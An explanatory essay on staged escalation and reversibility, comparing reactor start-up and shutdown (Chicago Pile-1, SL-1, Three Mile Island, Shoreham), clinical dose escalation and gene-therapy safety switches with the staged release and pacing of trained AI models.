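# Reversibility of escalation steps: reactor shutdown, clinical dosing and trained AI models

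## What do staged escalation and reversibility mean?

Staged escalation means raising a dose, a power level or a capability in steps, and checking the results before each next step. People use it when nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Drug developers do this when they first give a new compound to humans, and reactor crews do it when they start a new reactor. Researchers have proposed something similar for AI since at least 2016, and the head of a leading AI company recently did too.

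Staged escalation works best when people can undo a step if they dislike the result. A step is reversible if people can restore the earlier state without too much expense or effort, and soon enough to be useful. Otherwise it is irreversible, even if it causes no harm. For example, a patient who stops taking a pill will usually clear the drug from their body within days. But a trained AI model is a computer file, and once strangers have copies of it, the developer cannot get them back.

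### Raising a dose

A phase I trial is usually a drug's first test in people. Its main aim is to assess safety, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on cell and gene therapies, *Considerations for the Design of Early-Phase Clinical Trials* (2015). Where the disease is serious enough to justify some side effects, another major goal may be to find the maximum tolerated dose, which is the highest dose with acceptable toxicity.

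The classic design for raising doses in a clinical trial is called "three plus three". Doctors give three patients a low dose and watch for toxicity above a limit set beforehand. If no patient exceeds the limit, three new patients get the next higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and doctors raise the dose only if none of those three exceeds the limit. If two patients at the same dose exceed it, doctors stop raising the dose and use the next lower one as their estimate of the maximum tolerated dose.

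The check is fallible, and a little arithmetic gives its size. If a dose causes serious toxicity with probability $p$, the trial escalates past it with probability

$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 \cdot (1-p)^3,$$

where the first term is a clean first cohort and the second is one bad reaction followed by three clean patients. For $p = 0.1$ that comes to 91 percent. For $p = 0.5$ it is still 17 percent, so about one time in six the trial moves past a dose that poisons half of those who take it. The next cohort will probably expose the mistake, at the price of a few more patients. Statisticians have devised many rivals to this recipe, and choosing among them takes judgement. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TrialDesignBench*, paired 617 early cancer trials with designs that experts had validated, and none of the five leading language models they tested matched that standard.

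### Raising the power

When an atom splits in a reactor, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of new splits, or fissions, that each fission causes. The reaction dies away if the factor is below 1, sustains itself at 1 (physicists call this criticality), and grows above 1.

Enrico Fermi started up the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, under the stands of a university sports ground on December 2, 1942. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts how he ordered a control rod out by another twelve inches and predicted that the readings would now climb without levelling off. They doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing by a factor of about 16,000, and then Fermi shut the pile down. The multiplication factor had reached 1.0006,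 which is 0.06 percent above criticality. At roughly 0.65 percent above criticality, the reaction becomes prompt critical and outruns any human response, so Fermi had gone less than a tenth of the way to that point.

A modern power reactor goes through a longer sequence. After first criticality, the crew runs tests at a few percent of full power or less to measure how strongly the control rods absorb neutrons and whether the reaction weakens as the reactor heats up. During power ascension, the crew then raises power through a series of plateaus, commonly near 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. Each plateau can serve as a hold point, a stage at which escalation stops until set conditions are met. Idaho National Laboratory concludes in *Nuclear Energy*, from decades of reactors of different types, that successful operation takes careful verification at each stage. Useful output can come long after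 criticality. According to the website Live in the Future, the start-up Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 test reactor went critical on June 4, 2026, with electricity to follow in 2027.

### Raising the capability of an AI model

During a training run, computers feed text to a language model, compare its predictions with the words that came next, and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. When training ends, the developer saves the weights as a file. Anyone with that file, fairly standard software and enough chips can run the model.

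The file is small for what it contains. The largest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up three gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A model with a trillion weights would need about two terabytes, or one portable drive. Copying loses nothing, because a computer stores each weight as a fixed row of ones and zeros. The values can't drift slightly from copy to copy, and a checksum catches the occasional error, so the thousandth copy is identical to the first. Copying also leaves the original in place, whereas a vial of medicine empties as doctors use it and a reactor stays in one building.

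After the training run, a model may pass through three stages, each giving more people access. In internal use, the developer's staff and automated systems work with it. In hosted deployment, outsiders send requests to the developer's servers, where the weights stay. Trusted parties often get access first, and *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends private betas and pilot projects for this purpose. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone may download, run and modify them. Some models never reach the later stages.

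Escalation in AI can mean releasing a stronger model or giving more users access. OpenAI combined the two with GPT-2. It published the weights of a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, and used the intervals to look for misuse. The process resembled a dose-escalation trial in form, but at every stage OpenAI could only choose whether to take the next step, because other people already had copies of the previous version.

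Some developers have since written hold points into their own rules. Anthropic's scaling policy, in the version quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allowed the company to "deploy or store a model" if its capabilities were far enough below set thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. Such a condition on storage would be unusual in a drug protocol. Carpenter and Ezell point out in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that failed drugs sit on the shelf with little risk that anyone will seize them and put them to other uses. A shelved model is a file that a thief can copy, so they ask whether regulators should require approval before a large training run, long before any deployment.

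### Three meanings of "stopping"

People use "reversibility" to mean halting further exposure, restoring the earlier state, or containing what has already spread. Closing the tap on an overflowing bath halts further exposure, but the floor stays wet. Opening yesterday's saved copy of a document after a bad day's editing restores the earlier state. Keeping a child with chickenpox at home contains the spread, since the child is no less ill but the rest of the class may not catch it.

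A doctor who withholds the next dose halts exposure, and the patient's body then restores itself as far as it can. Containment is rarely an issue with an ordinary pill, because the drug doesn't spread to other patients. It matters for some gene therapies, because the FDA warns that patients may shed the viral carriers and pass them on to others. In a reactor, a scram (the rapid shutdown, usually by inserting control rods) halts the chain reaction, but the fuel continues to give off decay heat. Reactor containment relies largely on steel and concrete structures, which Fermi did not have.

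The developer of a hosted model can halt exposure by closing access. It can also perform a rollback, which puts an earlier version back into service. A rollback does not recall the answers the newer version gave, and competitors may already have used them for distillation, the training of another model on a model's outputs. If the weights have been published, the developer can only partly halt exposure, because it can take down its own download page but anyone who has the file can keep using the model.

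Carpenter and Ezell write that a regulator's power to pull a drug from the market makes the original approval "reversible at least in fact". Pulling the drug does reverse the approval and protect new patients, but it does not restore a liver the drug has already destroyed. A decision that is easy to reverse can therefore lead to irreparable harm, meaning damage that nobody can undo.

A step can also be irreversible without doing much harm. OpenAI cannot take back its release of GPT-2, but as far as anyone can tell, the release did no great damage. An irreversible step still loses option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The distinction between reversibility and harm matters in practice because a developer can usually tell beforehand whether it will be able to undo a step, while the stages exist to find out whether the step will do harm.

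### Who made the comparison

The drug analogy for algorithms goes back at least to 2016, when Andrew Tutt proposed an FDA-like institution for them. *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials*, a 2019 opinion piece in Wired co-written by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, brought it to a wider public. The piece criticised the software that selects what people see online, comparing it to a cold remedy made in a dormitory that permanently alters behaviour and still sells to billions. Such software normally runs on the platforms' own servers, so they could at least have switched it off after a failed trial.

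Later proposals applied the same analogy to large general-purpose models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, asked Congress in 2023 for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" covering large-scale deployment. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that AI development already has standard phases and that a regulator's approval gates would fit them well. For AI that reads medical images, Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) describes a four-phase plan: a small test set, a simulated clinic, a real clinic, and monitoring over time.

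*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by a physician with clinical trial experience, estimates what drug-style evidence would cost. If $n$ independent attempts to misuse a model all fail, the true success rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 attempts, close to the minimum number of participants that vaccine developers need. At $1 million per attempt, to imitate well-funded attackers, the testing would cost $3 billion.

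Carpenter and Ezell are the most useful sceptics here, because Carpenter has long studied the FDA. They mainly doubt enforcement and measurement. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have decades of statistics on it, but nobody has such a list for advanced AI. Carpenter and Ezell would let AI regulation develop by trial and error, as drug regulation did, but they concede that the worst AI risks, once they materialise, "may create conditions from which it is hard to escape".

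The reactor analogy began as a warning about surprise. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, from AI Impacts, describes the version Yudkowsky was using by about 2006. As workers add material to a nuclear pile, little happens until it reaches critical mass, and then the reaction moves faster than the people who assembled it. AI that improves AI might behave the same way. If so, staged methods have a problem, because a run of uneventful steps is little evidence about the next one. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* adds that Fermi's step was safe because he could calculate its result, and that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well. It also notes that an unknown effect at higher intensity could have left a "Chicago Exclusion Zone".

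Other writers modelled their proposals on reactor licensing. *Taking control* (2023) would prohibit AI development above a threshold of computing power unless the developer presents positive evidence of safety. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes requiring a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, at each of a list of thresholds. It cites the US nuclear regulator's requirement that reactor designs show an expected frequency of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. Both works concede that nobody yet knows how to make such a case for very advanced AI, so anyone who adopts these proposals should expect development to stop at a hold point until someone does.

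*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their AI models internally, notes that even a test reactor needs a safety analysis report and a security plan before anyone builds it. But the study puts reactors in an appendix and mainly compares AI with pathogens, toxins, new chemicals and pesticides. Like AI, these have a wide reach and a "difficulty to remediate", whereas reactor accidents usually stay more local. That seems the right way to sort the cases if the question is what can be undone.

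Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has drawn on both traditions. In June 2026, his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, and proposed that release be "blocked or reversed" when a model fails its safety tests. The essay allows that the most powerful systems may one day look more like weaponizable nuclear material and need stricter rules. By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was proposing speed limits on the loop in which AI is used to improve AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, illustrated the plan with a picture of Amodei lowering control rods into that loop, and contrasted the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law with the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström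 (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly short and would stop altogether. The pledge as Häggström quotes it also ends on a date, unlike a reactor's hold point, where the crew waits for a result.

All these plans specify what has to happen before the next step, but most give much less detail about reversing the step just taken. Fermi could push the rod back in and return the pile to roughly its state that morning. A developer that finds something alarming in weights it published last month can decline to publish the next set, but the published weights stay in circulation. How much of staged escalation remains if a developer can halt but can't reverse a step?

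## What does a reactor shutdown undo, and what does it leave behind?

A reactor crew stops a chain reaction by removing neutrons faster than fission supplies them. Control rods do this with elements such as boron or cadmium, which absorb neutrons without releasing new ones. In many pressurized-water reactors, electromagnets hold the shutdown rods above the core, and the rods fall in under their own weight if the crew cuts the current or the current fails. Boiling-water reactors drive their rods up from below with stored water pressure. An emergency shutdown, or scram, takes about two seconds, though times differ between designs.

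Two seconds can be ample or hopeless, depending on how fast the power is rising when the rods start to move. Physicists work this out from the reactivity, written $\rho$, which measures how far a reactor is from criticality:

$$\rho = \frac{k-1}{k},$$

where $k$ is the multiplication factor. Reactivity is zero at criticality and positive when the reaction is growing. Fermi's pile reached about 0.0006.

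### Why the rods are usually fast enough

In a typical water-cooled reactor, one fission leads to the next in roughly 20 millionths of a second. If every neutron acted that quickly, a reactivity of 0.001 would multiply the power by $e$ (about 2.7) every 0.02 seconds, and this would happen a hundred times while the rods were falling. A training page from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives an example without late neutrons in which power grows by a factor of 2 × 10<sup>86</sup> in one second.

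Reactors are controllable because a few neutrons arrive late. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, come out at the moment of fission. But some fragments of the split atoms emit a neutron only when they decay, seconds or even a minute later. *Reactor Physics* (nuceng.ca, 2005) sorts these delayed neutrons into six groups, with half-lives from about 0.2 to 55 seconds, and puts their share of all neutrons, written $\beta$, at 0.0065, or 0.65 percent.

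Delayed neutrons dominate the timing despite their small share. nuceng.ca's *Supplement to Chapter 8 of Reactor Theory Fundamentals* (2004) uses a single decay constant $\lambda$ of 0.08 per second for all six groups, which means an average delay of 12.5 seconds. Averaged over all neutrons, including prompt ones, the delay is about 0.08 seconds, some 4,000 times longer than the 20 millionths of a second that a prompt neutron needs.

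As long as the reactivity stays below $\beta$, the prompt neutrons can't keep the reaction going on their own, so its growth has to wait for the delayed ones. When a crew suddenly adds reactivity, the power first jumps by a factor of $\beta/(\beta-\rho)$, as lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) show. After that it grows by a factor of $e$ every

$$T \approx \frac{\beta-\rho}{\lambda\rho}$$

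seconds. For a reactivity of 0.001, the jump is 0.0065/0.0055, or 18 percent, and $T$ is 0.0055/(0.08 × 0.001), or about 70 seconds. During the two seconds that the rods need, the power grows by another 3 percent. It is then 22 percent above where it started, and the rods bring it down.

Now suppose the crew adds 0.008 instead. That is more than $\beta$, so the prompt neutrons sustain the reaction without any help, and the reactor is past prompt criticality. The delayed neutrons hardly matter any more, and the growth time becomes

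$$T \approx \frac{\Lambda}{\rho-\beta} = \frac{0.00002}{0.0015} \approx 0.013 \text{ seconds},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the 20 millionths of a second between fissions. After a tenth of a second the power is about 1,800 times higher. Two seconds would allow 150 multiplications by $e$, which no real reactor lives to complete, because something in the core boils, melts or bursts first. The step is eight times as large as in the first case, and the growth is about 5,000 times as fast.

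A reactor can be unsafe before its reactivity reaches 0.0065, the point of prompt criticality. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Stable Period Equation* (1993), part of a handbook for reactor operators, describes prompt criticality as a convenient marker on a curve that changes smoothly. With the six delayed-neutron groups counted separately, the growth time falls from about 55 seconds at a reactivity of 0.001 to about 7 seconds at 0.003 and about 1 second at 0.005. (The single-group formula gives 70 seconds at 0.001, which is slightly too long.) At 0.005, the first jump alone more than quadruples the power, and rods that take two seconds to insert are already too slow, although the reactor is still short of prompt critical. According to nuceng.ca, operation in which the excess approaches $\beta$ "cannot be allowed".

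A scram, or emergency shutdown, protects people only if the steps before it are small enough for it to act in time. Reactor engineers can plan for this because they know the delayed neutron fraction, $\beta$, to within a few percent, while AI developers have no comparable constant. Even $\beta$ drifts slightly as plutonium builds up in the fuel, because plutonium yields fewer delayed neutrons than uranium.

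The late neutrons slow the shutdown as well. If the rods subtract 0.05 of reactivity from a critical reactor, the fission power drops almost at once to about 12 percent of its earlier level. The rest fades more gently, because the slowest group of fragments keeps supplying neutrons, and within a couple of minutes it takes about 80 seconds to fall by each further factor of $e$. (At Chernobyl in 1986 the rods at first added reactivity.)

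### A step too large for any shutdown

SL-1 was a small military reactor at a testing station in Idaho. On January 3, 1961, a night crew came in to finish maintenance after the Christmas break. The reactor's central control rod had a history of sticking. According to Idaho National Laboratory, investigators concluded that one of the men pulled the rod up by hand to reconnect it to its drive mechanism.

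General Electric took the wrecked reactor apart and published its findings in *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962). Its engineers found the central rod jammed in its housing, 20 inches out. They estimated that the reactor would have gone critical with the rod at 16.7 inches, and that the last 3.3 inches brought the reactivity to about 0.024, more than three times $\beta$. If each of those inches added about the same reactivity, the rod had to move less than one inch to take the reactor from critical to prompt critical.

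The power then grew by a factor of $e$ roughly every four milliseconds and peaked near 19,000 megawatts. Atomic Insights' *Accident Consequences* puts that at more than 6,000 times the reactor's rating. Steam ended the rise by pushing water out of the core, since the reaction depends on water to slow the neutrons down. The control rods played no part in stopping it, because four were already fully inserted and the operator was holding the fifth.

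All three men died. The steam threw a seven-foot column of water against the lid of the vessel at about 160 feet per second, and the impact lifted the vessel nine feet. General Electric estimated that the vessel fell back into place two to four seconds after the rod first moved. Fission released 130 megawatt-seconds (36 kilowatt-hours) of energy, slightly more than an American home uses in a day, and less than 1 percent of it became kinetic energy.

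The chain reaction had stopped itself almost immediately, but the cleanup took 18 months and some 475 people. They tore down the reactor building and buried about 80,000 cubic feet of contaminated equipment and material. For much of that time they had to keep water out of the vessel because they couldn't rule out that it would restart the reaction. When engineers finally tested the damaged core in a tank, it was far from critical even when full of water.

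The job had probably required a much shorter pull, just enough to remove a clamp from the rod. The engineers considered whether chemical explosives or a hydrogen explosion could have moved the rod and ruled out both. In trials with a mock-up, people could lift the rod to 20 inches faster than the accident required. The report does not explain why anyone would pull the rod 20 inches "instead of 2".

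The changes after the SL-1 accident mostly limited the size and speed of the steps. What Is Nuclear's *The SL-1 disaster* lists two of the design lessons, which are to limit how fast a control rod can be withdrawn and to make sure that no single rod can make a shut-down reactor critical. Neither rule makes a scram faster. The Atomic Energy Commission also surveyed the country's 47 licensed reactors, and one supervisor recalled to Idaho National Laboratory that two-page procedures grew into thick books. Atomic Insights reports that SL-1 was more reactive than its designers had planned because strips of neutron-absorbing boron alloy in the core had been deteriorating. This had reduced the crew's margin before anyone moved the rod.

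TRIGA research reactors are an exception to the rule against prompt criticality. The IAEA notes that their operators exceed it on purpose to produce short pulses of neutrons. This is possible because the fuel, which contains hydrogen, weakens the reaction as soon as it heats up. The pulse ends within a fraction of a second without anyone moving a rod, and the fuel can be used for the next pulse. SL-1 also shut down through its own physics, but it destroyed its core in the process. A large step can be reversible if a mechanism at least as fast as the step reverses it, and engineers have to build that mechanism in beforehand.

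### The heat that a scram cannot stop

When a heavy atom splits, its fragments are radioactive. They keep decaying and giving off heat whether or not more atoms split. Control rods absorb neutrons, which has no effect on this decay, so even a perfect scram leaves all of it in place.

For a core that has been running for a long time, decay heat starts at about 6.5 percent of its power before shutdown. It falls to about 1.5 percent after an hour and 0.4 percent after a day. In a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat (about 1,000 of electricity), that means 195 megawatts at shutdown, 45 after an hour and 12 after a day. Published figures vary. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992) gives higher, rounder figures of 7, 2 and 1 percent, which would leave 30 megawatts after a day. Even 12 megawatts will boil away about 400 tonnes of cold water a day, so the reactor needs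 a continuous supply of replacement water.

Nick Touran, a nuclear engineer who runs an educational website, writes that there is "effectively no way to immediately shut a nuclear reactor all the way down". According to Touran (2011), the accidents that risk assessments find most likely to expose the public to radiation are usually those in which the plant can no longer remove the decay heat that continues after shutdown.

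Decay heat melted about half the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, after the reactor had shut down. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators failed, and the reactor scrammed within seconds, as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the system had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. A couple of hours after the chain reaction had ended, with decay heat down to about 1 percent of full power, the top of the core ran dry and began to melt. News 12's *Power of the People* calls it the most significant commercial nuclear accident in US history, although the radioactive release was small. Workers needed until 1990 to remove the damaged fuel.

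At Fukushima in Japan, the three reactors that were running on March 11, 2011 shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The earthquake also cut the site off from the electricity grid, so diesel generators took over the cooling. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators. Over the next few days all three cores melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Inserting the control rods faster would not have helped at either plant, because fission had already stopped and the reactors still needed days of reliable cooling to reach a safe state.

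Some newer designs make the plant less dependent on people and pumps while the decay heat fades, though they don't remove the heat any sooner. Touran describes water-cooled reactors with large pools high above the core, so gravity supplies cooling if the generators fail, and molten-salt reactors whose liquid fuel can drain into a tank that cools by itself.

Decay heat also depends on how long the reactor has been running and at what power, which is a good reason to raise power in stages. Suppose the same 3,000-megawatt plant scrams during its first tests at 5 percent of full power, or 150 megawatts. Its decay heat starts below 10 megawatts and is at most 0.6 megawatts after a day. The actual figure will be lower because many of the longer-lived fragments have had no time to build up. A crew that discovers a broken pump at this stage has much longer to deal with it than it would at full power.

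### Shoreham: a test that nobody could take back

Even a test at 5 percent of full power makes a plant radioactive. Opponents of a finished reactor on Long Island, about 60 miles east of New York City, went to court over this.

The Long Island Lighting Company had built the Shoreham plant for nearly $5.5 billion, against an original estimate of $65 million, according to the Long Island Power Authority's *Shoreham nuclear plant construction completed*. After Three Mile Island, Congress had made an emergency plan for the surrounding area a condition of an operating licence. New York State and Suffolk County concluded that nobody could evacuate Long Island in time, and they refused to take part in any such plan. Without them the plant would probably never receive its full-power licence, so they asked why the company should be allowed to contaminate it first.

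The company had divided its tests into four phases. It loaded the fuel in Phase I, between December 1984 and January 1985. In Phase II, over two days in February, it started a chain reaction at no more than 0.001 percent of full power, or roughly 25 kilowatts of heat, about as much as ten electric kettles. In Phase III, it would bring the plant to its working temperature and pressure at 1 percent of full power, and in Phase IV it would raise the power to 5 percent. The 1985 dispute was over Phases III and IV.

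Dale Bridenbaugh and Gregory Minor, two consultants for the state and county, estimated that if the plant never opened, these tests would waste $120 million on fuel that nobody else would buy, one or two million on other parts of the reactor, and "tens of millions" on cleanup. The company's vice president for nuclear operations called this about ten times too high. *Affidavit of John D. Leonard, Jr* (Leonard, 1985) put the extra cost at $13 million. The fuel had originally cost about $40 million, and Phase II had already reduced its resale value to zero, because once a chain reaction had run in it, rebuilding it for another reactor would require working behind radiation shielding and would cost more than buying new fuel.

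By Leonard's account, the fuel lost its value at the smallest step in the programme, a thousandth of 1 percent of full power. The opponents were trying to block the later steps, to 1 and 5 percent. Leonard had an obvious interest in saying so, but what it later took to get rid of the fuel largely supported the claim.

The company also had a serious case for testing early. A start-up is meant to find faults while they are still cheap to fix, and a plant that must shut down for repairs after it has begun to sell electricity loses a great deal of money. Leonard gave the example of Shoreham's emergency diesel generators. They had failed in July 1983, and lawyers were still arguing over the repairs more than 18 months later. The crews also needed practice on a live reactor, and Phases III and IV would give them some 6,000 hours of it. While the company waited, it paid up to $820,000 a month for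 outside experts on site, whether or not they had anything to test, and it risked losing about 600 skilled employees to plants that were already running. Small radioactive sources in the core, which the crew needed to calibrate its instruments, were losing half their strength every 60 days. If testing didn't start by the end of June, the company would have to open the reactor to replace them, which would add at least two months.

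In *Cuomo v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1985), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to stop the tests. The judges accepted that testing was an "irreversible change from the status quo" but found that it did not amount to irreparable harm, which the law required to be "both certain and great". Workers would receive some radiation, and there was a very small chance of a release. Money could not repair such injuries, but the judges thought them too unlikely to count. The company's arguments did not persuade them either. The benefits of early testing were real in theory but depended on the plant one day running at full power, and the company had hired its experts and bought its calibration sources at its own risk.

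The state and county had also warned that winning the case would do them no good once the tests were over. The judges treated this as a restatement of the irreparable-harm argument and set it aside. The company began testing on July 7, 1985. In *Cuomo v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), a different panel of the same court, the D.C. Circuit, dismissed the full case as moot. It noted that the company had already irradiated the core and that both sides expected further tests to add almost nothing. The panel never decided whether the regulator should have studied the environmental consequences first, so the state and county had been right that the tests would leave them with no useful ruling. Perhaps the physical change was too slight to justify a stay, but it also ended their chance of a ruling, and the first panel did not weigh that loss separately.

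In February 1989 Shoreham's owner agreed to hand the plant over to the state for dismantling. Two months later it still took a full-power licence, to show that the reactor could run, but it never sold any electricity from the plant. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Aging Nuclear Power Plants* (1993), a study for Congress, all the tests together used the fuel about as much as two days at full power would have.

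The same study reports an estimated total of $186 million for decommissioning the plant, but does not separate out what the tests added. It also reports that the new owner agreed to pay another utility $45 million to take the fuel, so Leonard was right that the fuel had no resale value and, if anything, was too optimistic. The $13 million for cleaning up looks low, though. Phase II lasted about a day and a half at no more than 0.001 percent power, so it accounted for less than one part in 100,000 of the fuel's total use. Nearly all the radioactivity the dismantlers faced must have come from the later tests.

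The work of undoing an escalation step isn't proportional to the size of the step. The Office of Technology Assessment gives 602 curies of radioactivity for Shoreham, excluding the fuel, against 16,000 for Shippingport, a small Pennsylvania reactor that had run for decades. The dismantlers at Shoreham still expected a higher total radiation dose, 190 person-rem against 155, because they had to cut up the reactor vessel, whereas the Shippingport crew had removed theirs in one piece.

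Was it a mistake to test early? Let $p$ be the chance, as people saw it in 1985, that the plant would eventually open. Let $B$ be what early testing saves if it does and $C$ what it wastes if it doesn't. Testing early pays if $pB > (1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

Suppose early tests would have brought the opening forward by one month, and a month's output was worth about $24 million (810 megawatts at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour). If $C$, the cost of undoing the tests, was the company's figure of $13 million, testing made sense if the plant had at least a 35 percent chance of opening. If it was $150 million, close to what the opponents claimed, the plant needed at least an 86 percent chance. The two sides could have agreed about the politics of Long Island and still disagreed about the tests, because their estimates of $C$ were so different.

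The regulator took more care over that cost a few years later at Seabrook in New Hampshire, where Massachusetts was refusing to help with an emergency plan and the lead owner was bankrupt. In December 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required a decommissioning fund before it would allow low-power testing. Testing was also limited to the equivalent of 0.75 hours at full power, about a sixty-fourth of what Shoreham had run. The New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution, which opposed the plant, pointed out in its *Interveners' Motion for a Stay of Low Power Operation* (1989) that the bond behind the fund would pay out only if the commission denied a full-power licence, so the owners could prevent a payout by withdrawing their application.

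Seabrook's opponents argued in the motion that it was "virtually impossible" to protect the crowds on the nearby beaches, and that there was no reasonable prospect of the plant ever running at full power. Their forecast and their reasons were much the same as those of Shoreham's opponents. Seabrook received its full-power licence in March 1990 and has produced electricity since that year.

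## How are biological tests staged when a treatment cannot be withdrawn?

To undo an ordinary prescription, a doctor stops it and waits for the body to clear the drug, a period called washout. The liver and kidneys remove most drugs at a rate proportional to the amount left, so the amount halves over a fixed time, the half-life. After $n$ half-lives, a fraction $(1/2)^n$ remains. Doctors usually consider washout complete after five half-lives, when about 3 percent of the drug is left.

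A drug can take anywhere from hours to most of a year to leave the body after the last dose. Ibuprofen has a half-life of about two hours, so a tablet taken at bedtime is almost gone by breakfast. Amiodarone, which steadies the heartbeat, has an average half-life of about 58 days, so someone who stops taking it because of side effects will still have about an eighth of it in their body six months later.

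The effects of a drug can also outlast the drug. Aspirin leaves the blood within a couple of hours, but it disables blood platelets for the rest of their lives, and the body needs about ten days to replace them. Thalidomide, a sedative introduced in the 1950s, leaves the body within a day or two, but a single dose at the wrong point in early pregnancy could stop a child's arms from forming.

A patient who takes a daily pill for a year takes 365 small doses, and the doctor can stop or change the treatment after any of them. A treatment that works for life after one dose replaces all those decisions with one. Researchers can still raise the dose in stages, but they have to test each stage in a different person.

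### How the FDA adapts the stages

Some newer treatments last longer than a pill but are not permanent. *A phase 1 trial of lipid-encapsulated mRNA encoding a monoclonal antibody* (August, Attarwala and colleagues, 2021) tested an infusion that causes the body's cells to make an antibody against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The infusion's fatty carrier had a half-life of roughly 7 to 13 hours, but the antibody's was about 69 days. By the five-half-lives rule, the antibody would take nearly a year to clear. The researchers planned to follow the volunteers, who were healthy adults, for 12 months.

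The FDA considers the risks of most cell and gene therapies unacceptable for healthy volunteers because the effects may be permanent. The sickest patients are not always the right choice either. A treatment that might damage eyesight, for example, is more dangerous to someone with little sight left than to someone with more. FDA guidance also suggests that early trials might exclude people who will soon need an organ transplant, since some of these products provoke antibodies that could make a later transplant fail.

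The starting dose of a cell or gene therapy is harder to choose than that of a pill. The usual rules for scaling a dose from animals to people work less well for living cells and viral carriers, and researchers generally can't track how the body absorbs and clears these products as they would with a chemical. Starting very low is the natural precaution, but Kaemmerer (2018), in *How will the field of gene therapy survive its success?*, points out that it may use up the first patients' only chance of treatment on a dose too small to help. Their immune systems may learn to attack the carrier, which can rule out a second, larger dose.

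Developers have often raised the dose about threefold at a time ($\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$), so two raises make a tenfold increase. Many trials of ordinary cancer drugs use smaller raises, of a third or a half, as they approach the toxic range. Developers probably take bigger steps with these treatments, even though they can't be withdrawn, because a trial with many small steps would run out of patients. Many of the diseases are rare, supplies of the product are limited, and each patient can usually test only one dose. The FDA doesn't require threefold steps and wants developers to adjust them to the risks seen in animal and human data.

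The number of people at each dose also matters. The three-plus-three design is common for cancer treatments, but the FDA warns that its groups may be too small when the disease is less serious and patients have less reason to accept risk. The chikungunya trial shows how little can be learned from a small group. Of six people who received a single medium dose, one reported side effects that the doctors attributed to the treatment. In another group of six, who received two doses of the same size a week apart, five did, though the second dose caused no more trouble than the first. The two groups had taken different preventive medicines beforehand, which may explain part of the difference, but with only six people in each group, chance could explain much of it.

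Trials can also space out patients through sentinel dosing, in which one or two people receive a new treatment before the rest of their group and doctors wait to see what happens to them. A disastrous trial in London in March 2006 showed the danger of not waiting. Staff gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men, about ten minutes apart. Its effects took roughly an hour to appear, and by then nearly all of the men had received it. All six suffered failure of several organs, but all survived.

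The FDA describes a similar practice for first tests of a gene therapy, in which doctors wait between treating each of the first few people and then between groups. The wait should be long enough for acute and somewhat delayed reactions to appear, but also "practical in the context of overall development timelines". Most early trials should also have stopping rules, which specify how many deaths or serious reactions will suspend enrolment and dosing. This suspension is a hold point from which the trial may resume, perhaps with a lower dose or without the patients most at risk.

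Waiting a few weeks between patients does not protect later patients from harm that takes years to appear. In an early gene-therapy trial in France, doctors treated children born without a working immune system by inserting a missing gene into their blood-forming cells. In some cells, the gene landed where it switched on a neighbouring gene that drives cell growth. The French team reported in 2008 that four of the nine children whom the treatment had helped developed leukaemia between 31 and 68 months after treatment. Kaemmerer writes that doctors treated the leukaemia successfully, but according to the team's report, chemotherapy failed in one of the four.

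The FDA recommends at least a year of follow-up for most of these products, and 15 years if the carrier inserts itself into the patient's DNA or can lie dormant in the body. Long follow-up helps doctors catch a late leukaemia in people already treated, but the developer usually doesn't have to finish it before starting the next trial or applying to sell the treatment. Requiring developers to finish it first would add 15 years to each stage, and many patients with fatal diseases would die waiting.

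### Safety switches

All this caution is needed because, as Kaemmerer puts it, there is "no way to turn it off". Regulators could relax some of it if a gene therapy came with an antidote, and researchers have built several such antidotes.

The best-tested safeguard is a switch that kills the treated cells. Caspase-9 is a protein that starts a cell's self-destruction when two copies join. Researchers can add a modified version, inducible caspase-9, to cells before giving them to a patient. The modified copies join only in the presence of a particular drug, which has little other effect. Di Stasi and colleagues (2011), in *Inducible Apoptosis as a Safety Switch for Adoptive Cell Therapy*, gave immune cells modified in this way to five young patients who had received stem-cell transplants. In four of them, the donated cells began to attack the patient's tissues, a common and sometimes fatal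 complication. One dose of the drug destroyed more than 90 percent of the modified cells within 30 minutes, and the attack ended and did not return.

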